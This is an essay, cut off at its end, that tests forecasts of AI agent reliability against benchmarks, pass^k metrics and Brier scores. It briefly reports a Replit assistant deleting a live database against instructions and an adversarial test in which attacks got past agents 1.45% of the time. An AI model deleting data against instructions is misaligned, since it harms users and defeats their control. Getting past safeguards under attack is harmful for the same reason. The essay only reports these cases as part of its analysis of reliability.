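# Testing forecasts of AI agent reliability against benchmarks and demonstrations

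## What the forecast says and what its terms mean

*AI 2027* is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop in the years after 2025, written as a story with dated chapters. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander released it in April 2025. An early chapter, "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents", is about AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The five wrote that the agents of mid-2025 would be "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable", and that many companies would still find ways to fit them into their work.

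Kokotajlo left his governance job at OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Lifland is a forecaster with a strong public record, Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, Dean was a student at Harvard, and Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it livelier. They said their goal was predictive accuracy, but they also presented the story as one of many possible futures. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to come true, but that a detailed story provides specific hypotheses, even when a particular one is unlikely. The sentence about agents is therefore a best guess within a narrative, with no probability attached.

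The rest of the chapter narrows the forecast's meaning somewhat. The story describes two kinds of agent. Personal assistants order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, and few people use them. Coding and research agents begin to transform their professions out of public view. The coding agents take instructions over Slack and make large changes on their own, sometimes saving hours or even days, and the research agents spend half an hour searching the web to answer a question. The best performance costs hundreds of dollars a month. The footnotes to *AI 2027* give some numbers, including scores of 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Neither footnote specifies how often an agent must fail to count as unreliable. The story also implies that agents become more reliable in early 2026, when its leading company releases a "more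 capable and reliable" model.

### Rival forecasts

Company heads were more hopeful about 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Financial Times that AI would be able to do what a PhD student or early-career professional can do that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025) includes both statements alongside Marcus's own prediction of 1 January 2025 that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses.

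Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, expected this because, in his view, the models mimic the words people use when they carry out a task without understanding what they are doing. They don't understand, for instance, what it means to delete a database. The mimicry works only some of the time. He argued that each of the many steps in an agent's task is another chance for an error, and that sooner or later the errors cause a failure. For illustration (the numbers are not his), an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time gets through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and the errors would make the whole task fail only if the agent never repaired a mistake.

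A few months before *AI 2027* appeared, Marcus (2025) wrote in *AI agents hype versus reality redux* that dependable agents would not arrive that year or in the next two, and probably not this decade outside narrow uses. Unreliable agents in mid-2025 would therefore fit both forecasts equally well. The forecasts differ about later years, so only evidence from later models can distinguish between them.

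The year before, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had described capability and reliability as "somewhat orthogonal", meaning that they can change separately. They made this claim in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* (2024), an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. A system that performs a task correctly 90% of the time is capable of the task but can't do it reliably, and the techniques that got it to 90% are unlikely to get it to 100%. Whether 90% is good enough depends on the use. Ad targeting tolerates many errors, but a travel agent that books the wrong destination one time in ten will lose its customers. The claim doesn't depend on whether the models understand anything, so someone who rejects Marcus's explanation can still accept it.

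### The basic terms

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In one such loop, the model picks an action, such as a web search or a piece of code to run, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a loop of this kind on one of their two tests in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and they caution that a different scaffold could give a qualitatively different picture of reliability. A score therefore applies to the model and scaffold together.

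A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers run in the same way on different systems and score by the same rule. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 customer service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one of the shop tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. A second language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change orders, and it must follow a policy document.

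When the conversation ends, an automated grader compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and marks the result as pass or fail. In this case the database must show the return of the bottle and no other change, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The grader inspects the database because an agent's closing message proves little. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly notes in its engineering advice that an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists. The check can still be too lenient. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass even if it broke the shop's policy by processing the return without first asking the customer to confirm.

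A demonstration is a published account of an agent doing one task, which the publisher has chosen. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, for example, its announcement opened with an animation of the agent booking a trip on Expedia. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged its own scenario's sentence on unreliable agents "broadly accurate" and mentioned the animation as a parallel to the burrito order. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes a well-known failure of the same product, which spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Someone chose that episode too, and neither account includes the number of other attempts.

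Capability is what an agent can do at least sometimes under favourable conditions, and the Expedia booking is evidence of that. Reliability is broader than a high success rate, and covers how dependably an agent succeeds across repeated runs and small changes in conditions, and how predictable and limited its failures are. Rabanser and colleagues, who split reliability into twelve measures, give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". An agent that rarely fails is also unreliable if one of its failures is disastrous, and they cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In *New Paper*, their blog post on the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish accuracy, which concerns the rate of failures, from reliability, which concerns their nature.

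### Two agents with the same average

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) credits it to work by Chen and colleagues in 2021. It suits programming, where one success is enough because tests can identify the working program among the failed ones. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct result.

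If an agent has the same probability p of success on each independent attempt at a task, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. With one attempt the two measures are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level and pass^k falls or stays level.

Two agents can both score 60% in different ways. The variable agent has a 60% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. The fixed agent always solves the same 60% of the tasks and always fails the others. Over five attempts at a task, the variable agent fails every time with probability 0.4^5, about 1%, so its pass@5 is 99%. It succeeds every time with probability 0.6^5, so its pass^5 is about 8%. The fixed agent's pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%, because repeating a task never changes its result.

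| Attempts (k) | Variable agent, pass@k | Variable agent, pass^k | Fixed agent, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 22% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 8% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 1.7% | 60% |

Only the variable agent fits the forecast. It can do everything on the list, which is the impressive part, and nobody can count on it for anything on the list. The fixed agent has a limited range, but inside that range it's perfectly dependable, and a user who has learned where the range ends can plan around it. (A newcomer who hasn't learned this yet may find the two hard to tell apart. Repeating a failed task is the quickest way to find out: the variable agent will often succeed on the second try and the fixed agent never will.)

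An average score doesn't show any of this. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticizes SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software problems, for scoring a single attempt per problem, which can't show variation between runs. One simple remedy is to divide pass^k by the single-run score. *SEATauBench* (2026), a customer service benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, does this with three runs. The fixed agent gets 100% on that ratio and the variable agent gets 36%.

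Real agents fall between purely variable and purely fixed. When Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on their shop tasks, it succeeded about 61% of the time on a single run and about 25% of the time on eight runs in a row. With the same single-run average, a purely variable agent would have succeeded on all eight runs about 2% of the time, and a purely fixed one 61%. So GPT-4o could nearly always do some tasks, while its results on others changed from run to run. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the computations behind published research, reports a similar pattern. On its hardest version, an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded 22% of the time on one run and 9% on three in a row, where a purely variable agent would have managed about 1%. Both results are for a 2024 model and don't show how well later models perform.

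An estimate of pass^8 from a few runs can be far from the true value. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, whereas 0.8^8 is about 17%. The lower figure comes from the estimator that Yao and colleagues recommend. There are 45 ways to choose 8 of the 10 runs, and just one contains only successes, so the estimate is 1/45. Such estimates average out to the true value over many batches of ten runs, but one more success in this batch would have raised the estimate from 2.2% to 20%.

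The example also shows why the forecast is consistent when it describes companies adopting unreliable agents. A programmer who can immediately see whether the code works needs the variable agent to succeed only once, which takes fewer than two attempts on average at a 60% success rate. Rabanser and colleagues similarly explain the wide use of coding assistants by noting that a person reviews the output before it takes effect. The same agent would be a liability if it handled customers' refunds unattended.

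The same agent can therefore produce a striking demonstration and a string of failures in the same week. Suppose a company makes five attempts at a task and publishes the best. The variable agent will succeed at least once 99% of the time, and a much worse agent, which succeeds on only 30% of attempts, will do so 83% of the time. An excellent agent, which succeeds on 95% of attempts, is all but certain to succeed at least once. The published video would look the same in each case, so it does little to distinguish an unreliable agent from a reliable one. A reliable agent can also produce many stories of failure. If it succeeds 99 times in 100 and handles a million tasks a day, it still fails 10,000 times a day, more than enough to fill social media with the bungled tasks that *AI 2027* also predicted. To test the forecast, an observer needs to know how many attempts the agent made and what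 happened in the ones that weren't publicized.

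## How the forecast can be tested and how it has been graded

The sentence in *AI 2027* leaves open more than the number of attempts. A testable version might have predicted, for example, that on 31 December 2025 no agent on sale for $200 a month or less would pass more than half of the shop tasks in τ-bench eight times out of eight without human help. Anyone could check that claim and get nearly the same answer. But it is much narrower than the original, because an agent could fail at the shop tasks and do well at everything else. A fair test needs claims that are narrow enough to check but still provide evidence about the broad one.

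### What to settle in advance

The population of tasks matters most, because an agent that is dependable at one kind of work can be hopeless at another. *AI 2027* put burrito orders and large code changes in the same chapter, while a forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* covers only software tasks that are quick and easy to check and need few new ideas. Under this forecast, by the end of 2026 agents should succeed half the time on such tasks that would take a person years or decades, but 90% of the time only on those that would take hours or days. Success on a huge task is therefore consistent with the forecast and shouldn't be mistaken for evidence of reliability.

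The standard of success can also make a forecast hard to grade. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gave a 20% chance that by the end of the year an AI could write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, according to her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that passed a formal proof checker. Several people then told her that the agents couldn't have explained the work well enough to write the papers. She felt that the agents had beaten the forecast "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, but she had worded it as a forecast about writing a paper.

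A forecaster must also decide how many attempts and how much human help to allow. In another forecast, Cotra predicted that an AI would make a simple visual novel (a choose-your-own-adventure game) from a one-paragraph request. The online store Steam already sells games that their makers advertise as made almost entirely by AI, but Cotra suspects that most of these makers did much more than write one paragraph.

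In her January post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argued that an agent's exact budget seldom matters, because an agent usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it for much less than a person would charge. In doubtful cases she would allow roughly the cost of hiring a person. Her forecast that an agent could organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests turned out to be one of these. In August she thought agents might already manage the whole party, but only if someone put more effort into the scaffold, and spent more money on computing, than a child's party is worth.

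Finally, a forecast needs a threshold and a date. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, gives each of its predictions a named event, a threshold and a deadline. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked this as a miss a year later, but the prediction came true soon afterwards. A strict deadline penalises forecasts that come true late. Forecasts about agents still need one, because even Marcus expects agents to become one of the greatest time-savers in history eventually, though probably not with today's kind of language model.

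One open prediction in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to its model. The threshold is precise, but the prediction doesn't specify which agent has to meet it. Companies run many agents, and some will halve their failure rates in a given month by luck or because the tasks happened to be easier. If a company reports its best case, the prediction comes true whether or not agents in general learn from their work.

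### Three meanings of "unreliable"

"Unreliable" can mean that an agent often fails, that it succeeds at a task one day and fails at it the next, or that its failures are unpredictable or disastrous. Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others.

To refute the claim that agents often fail, a tester would need to show that they have a high average success rate on a fair sample of the tasks people want done. The sample doesn't have to be large. If an agent passes 190 of 200 randomly chosen tasks, its true success rate is probably within about three percentage points of 95%. Choosing the tasks fairly is the difficult part, because a list of tasks that agents are known to do well could produce the same score even if agents often failed at other tasks.

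Testing for inconsistency requires repeated runs. If pass^k hardly drops below the single-run score as k grows, the agent is consistent, even if the score is low. The fixed agent described earlier is perfectly consistent and still fails two tasks in five. A tester would also have to reword the tasks and vary the conditions, because an agent might be consistent only when these stay the same.

Severe failures are the hardest to rule out, because they can be rare. If disasters strike independently with probability q per task, an agent gets through n tasks without one with probability (1 − q)^n. For q = 1% and n = 300 this comes to about 5%. A clean record over 300 tasks is therefore enough to rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a disaster rate above about 1%, and no more than that. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks. Marcus cites a test of attacks on AI agents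 by Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and a large group of collaborators. Attackers got past even the most secure system 1.45% of the time, which came to more than 1,500 successful attacks. A system that resists 98.55% of attacks has an excellent average, but one success can be enough to do great damage. (Ordinary customers don't set out to break the agent, so this figure isn't a failure rate for everyday use.)

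Predictability needs a different test, in which the user or the agent would estimate the chance of success before each task and the tester would compare the estimates with the results. An agent that fails 30% of the time but nearly always warns of the failure is much easier to work with than one that fails 10% of the time without warning.

*AI 2027* doesn't make clear which meaning it intends. It mentions cherry-picked examples, but a company can cherry-pick either the best run of an inconsistent agent or the best task of a consistent one. It also mentions tasks bungled in hilarious ways, which suggests unpredictable failure. A grader who doesn't first choose one meaning can usually find one that fits the evidence.

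### Why failures persist as agents improve

People give better agents harder work, so the failure rate in daily use can stay about the same for years even if the agents improve at every kind of task. The table shows an invented example.

| Length of task | Success, year 1 | Success, year 2 | Share of requests, year 1 | Share of requests, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 98% | 50% | 10% |
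| 1 hour | 60% | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 10% | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| All requests | 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The users in this example see three failures in ten requests in both years, and could reasonably complain that nothing has changed. But if they had kept making the first year's requests, their success rate would have risen from 70% to 91%. Stories of failed tasks will therefore keep appearing at almost any level of capability. Only a comparison on the same tasks can show whether agents have become more reliable.

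The problem affects some of the best data on real work. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their agents succeed at tasks their own staff give them. According to Naam's November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's benchmark results to current models are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. The original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too long. He also found that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implies.

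Naam's explanation is that real work is messy, while benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. This is probably a large part of the answer. But the staff chose which tasks to give the agents, and they may have chosen differently as the agents improved. Sorting the tasks by length corrects for a shift towards longer tasks, but not for a shift towards vaguer instructions or more tangled code among tasks of the same length. The gap between real work and the benchmarks is evidence that agents are less dependable than their scores suggest, but the slow growth is weaker evidence that they have stopped becoming more dependable.

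Keeping the tasks fixed also has drawbacks. Companies train for well-known tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that some people's job is to raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified. And as agents approach a perfect score, the old tasks no longer resemble the work people want done. A tester can partly avoid these problems by running old and new agents side by side on fresh tasks that neither company has seen, but only if the old agents are kept available.

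### Scoring forecasts that come with a probability

A forecast made at 80% should fail one time in five, so a single failure doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong. The usual way to grade a set of such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If f is the probability given to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then for N forecasts

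Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A lower score is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

A forecast of 80% adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 20%, the two values are swapped. If a forecaster's 80% events happen 80% of the time and their 20% events happen 20% of the time, their average score will be 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

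The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is p, the expected score for a forecast of f is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can reduce only the first term, which is zero when f equals p, so exaggerating or hedging towards 50% doesn't help. The second term comes from chance. Neither the sentence in *AI 2027* nor Marcus's prediction for 2025 includes a probability, so neither can have a Brier score, and people have had to grade them by judgement.

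### Verdicts on the agents of 2025

The most direct assessment of the sentence is by Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who wrote it and, in February 2026, reviewed the scenario's account of 2025. In a two-sentence comment on the passage about unreliable agents, they called it "broadly accurate" and added that coding agents were possibly slightly more reliable than they had expected.

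They graded the numerical predictions in much more detail. For each one, they estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario, and they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was "surprisingly slow". In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion.

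The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The two graders averaged over categories of prediction because seven of the fifteen predictions are about computing power, which they thought would count for too much in a plain average. A plain average gives 75%. The result for METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, depends on which curve progress is compared with. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error. A note they added to the AI Futures Project post in July 2026 raised the overall pace to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis.

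A pace of 65% or 75% doesn't measure how reliable agents were. The closest figure to a failure rate in the post is the SWE-bench result, in which the best agent failed about a quarter of a set of mostly small software problems, with one attempt at each. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't use it to support their verdict on reliability, and they gave no other rate. They had set no threshold in April 2025 either, so it is hard to think of a plausible result that would have forced them to call the sentence wrong. One could call an agent unreliable in practice whether it failed half its tasks or a tenth of them. In the comments, a reader made a similar complaint about the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", because the scenario never specified how often.

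They also graded their own predictions. The post reports several predictions that ran behind and one remark about coding agents that counts against them, so it doesn't seem written to make the scenario look good. But even honest graders have to interpret vague words, and the people who chose those words will tend to interpret them as they meant them. The State of AI Report team also grades its own predictions and admits that this is a problem. It publishes a reason with every grade and advises readers to be suspicious of its "partial" verdicts. Five of its ten grades for 2025 predictions were partials, more than in any earlier year.

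With five months of 2025 left, Marcus wrote that all the big companies had released agents and that, to his knowledge, none was reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. He cited a test by the company Penrose in which AI systems kept a running account balance from a year of real transactions, and their errors tended to build up over time. He also cited a Carnegie Mellon benchmark of office work with failure rates of 70% on some tasks. These are measured results, but he picked them to support a prediction he had already made, and the Penrose test took place before the release of ChatGPT agent. He also didn't say whether programming counts as a narrow use. If it doesn't, he would have to explain why customers were paying for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

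Newport, a computer scientist who reported on the question for the *New Yorker*, made the same distinction. He accepted that agents had become impressively good at programming, but concluded that nothing comparable had appeared for other kinds of work. Radical Ventures, an investment firm, reached a similar view when it reviewed its own predictions for 2025. It said that products that control a web browser "demo well" but didn't work dependably enough for everyday use, and that none had found a mass audience. An investor in AI has little reason to criticize such products, so its agreement with two critics carries some weight. However, all three judgments rest mostly on impressions of the same few products.

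The State of AI Report also predicted that, in the year to autumn 2026, a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by agents, and that spending on advertising to agents would reach $5 billion. As far as the report could establish, neither happened. It had also predicted that an agent would make a meaningful scientific discovery, from hypothesis to finished paper. Three groups claimed such a discovery, but scientists didn't broadly agree that the findings were significant, and the report graded this prediction as partial. The shopping result is consistent with agents being too unreliable to trust with money, but also with agents working well and shoppers preferring to choose for themselves.

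### Forecasts with numbers attached

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would develop by the end of 2025, and 421 replied. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents were fairly new to AI work, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they weren't a representative sample of experts. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were as follows.

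| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

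The respondents were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, so late respondents had an easier task. The respondents did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

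Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also took part. They did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

AI Digest asked forecasters to predict the highest score, not how often an agent would repeat a success, so its survey tests the "impressive" half of the sentence much better than the "unreliable" half. The OSWorld result is relevant to the "unreliable" half if "unreliable" means a low average score. Its tasks are things like adding page numbers to a document, and at the end of 2025 the best agent still failed more than a quarter of them. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate expected by people who think advanced AI is near, and more useful at the rate expected by people who think it is distant. Epoch AI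 thought the survey largely supported this, except that revenue grew faster than either group had predicted.

Cotra came third among the 421. Her ten forecasts for 2026 come in pairs. Each pair has an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she put at about 20%. She scored them on 13 August with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

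| Field | Forecast at 80% | August 2026 | Forecast at 20% | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute video | Not yet, but close | A film of festival standard, over ten minutes | Not yet |
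| Game design | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A ten-hour text game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

If the year had ended on that day and the visual novel counted as done, the squared errors for the eight clear results would add up to 0.92. The Brier score for all ten tasks would be 0.16 if the party and the mathematics paper both counted as done, or if neither did. Counting only the party would give 0.10, which is very good. Counting only the paper would give 0.22, which is barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. The score therefore depends heavily on two disputed verdicts. It is also provisional, because several tasks may still be done by 31 December, and one more success on a task forecast at 80%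 would improve it.

Cotra judged that AI progress was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on track in logistics and video. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She cautioned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

Most of the tasks need only one success. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, which was enough to settle that task, though nobody knows how often it would succeed again. But the forecast for Slay the Spire 2 is about a win rate. The best evidence Cotra found was an agent with software built specially for the game, which won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. The wedding also depends on reliability, since an agent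 that forgets the caterer can't try again the next day. Cotra expected that problems of "reliability and judgment would really bite hard" in a project of that size. She was confident that no agent had organized a wedding from start to finish, because she would have heard about it. Agents beat her forecasts most clearly on tasks where one success was enough and a program could check it, as the sentence in *AI 2027* would suggest. With only ten tasks, this could also be chance.

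A forecast can specify a success rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions from spring 2026 of the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of that year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and 3 hours among the public. Experts gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same chance for 2028.

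In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) dates the three-hour mark to April. Naam puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at four hours, which would already exceed all three medians. The forecasters expected about a doubling over the rest of the year. By either estimate, most of that increase, or more, came within weeks of their answers.

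On this measure, even the experts were too pessimistic about agents. But an 80% horizon is an average over tasks, and an agent working at that horizon still fails one task in five. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead objected in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows what horizon an agent would need before a company preferred it to its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

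### Gradings since October 2026

The verdicts on 2025 don't hold for 2026. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they had underestimated how much agents would improve at programming over the previous three to five months. In October, Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of progress with a wide range of predictions. He found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, that experts had predicted somewhat slower progress, and that only the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the speed it described. Todd also reported his own misses, such as predicting a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, when the best score had already reached 94% by September. Like the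 AI Digest survey, his comparison covers benchmark scores, revenue and adoption but contains no results from repeated runs.

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week study inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was now making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if this is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The result was also a serious miss for their own forecasting model. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%.

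Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying competitors could have used it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's own range is 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Naam also points to a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

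Naam's figures of nine and sixteen minutes appeared in the same month as this estimate, but they measure something different. METR estimated how fast a company's research moves when people use agents and check their work, while Naam looked at how often an agent finishes a task it is given. Both findings could be true despite the apparent contradiction, because people who review the results, like the programmer described earlier, can gain a great deal from agents that often fail.

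## Benchmarks that repeat the same task

In 2024, Yao and colleagues tested reliability on τ-bench by running the same tasks several times. Rabanser and colleagues also repeated tasks, but they varied the conditions and compared 15 models released over about two years. They concluded that agents had become far more accurate but only slightly more reliable, though this depends on how they defined reliability and combined their measures. If they are right, the sentence in *AI 2027* could still describe agents long after 2025, however fast their scores rise.

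### How the test worked

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, dates from March 2024. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, and the newest, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May.

The researchers tested each agent on two benchmarks. The first was a 165-question part of GAIA. People typically get more than 90% of these questions right, but an agent needs several steps to answer one, such as searching the web, opening a file and running a calculation. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. According to their page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling,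 so an agent that obeyed the policy would have failed those tasks on every run.

The researchers first ran each task five times under identical conditions. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero where the model supported it. Results can still vary at zero because changes in a provider's server load slightly alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic.

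The researchers then changed the conditions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. One version of a question about the population of the French capital read "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". In other runs, they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into the agent's tool calls with a probability of 0.2. They also changed the format of the data, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 appeared as 2:00 PM.

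After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the transcripts for rule violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount or access to an account without an identity check.

### The four scores

Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

Consistency concerns whether an agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. Its most important part is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, then

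outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Because of the square, an agent that always fails a task gets the same score on it as one that always completes it, so an agent that always fails every task gets a perfect 1. The full consistency score also includes how similar the agent's actions were between runs and how much its time and costs varied.

Five runs make an agent look more consistent than it is. If the true success rate is 50%, the true score is 0, but five runs can't split evenly. They split 3–2 (a score of 0.04), 4–1 (0.36) or 5–0 (1), and the average of these, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.2. For any success rate,

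expected score from five runs = 0.2 + 0.8 × true score

| True success rate on a task | True score | Average score from five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The bias doesn't favour one agent over another, but it shrinks the differences between them by a fifth. The researchers accepted it because they wanted to describe the runs they had observed. It is much smaller than the error it replaced, a mistake in the preprint's formula that gave a score of zero to every task with even one deviating run. The range of 30% to 75% in the blog post by Rabanser and colleagues predates the correction. The corrected averages over the two benchmarks run from 0.55 to 0.87.

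Robustness is a ratio of two success rates:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

with a ceiling of 1. An agent that drops from 60% to 48% when users reword their requests has a prompt robustness of 0.8. The overall robustness score averages the ratios for rewording, faults and changes of format.

Predictability applies the Brier score to the agent's confidence ratings:

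predictability = 1 − Brier score

An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, which becomes important below.

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much it matters:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Only the worst violation in a run counts, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The researchers left safety out of the overall reliability score because a good average could hide a rare disaster. The overall score is the plain average of the other three scores.

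### What changed in two years

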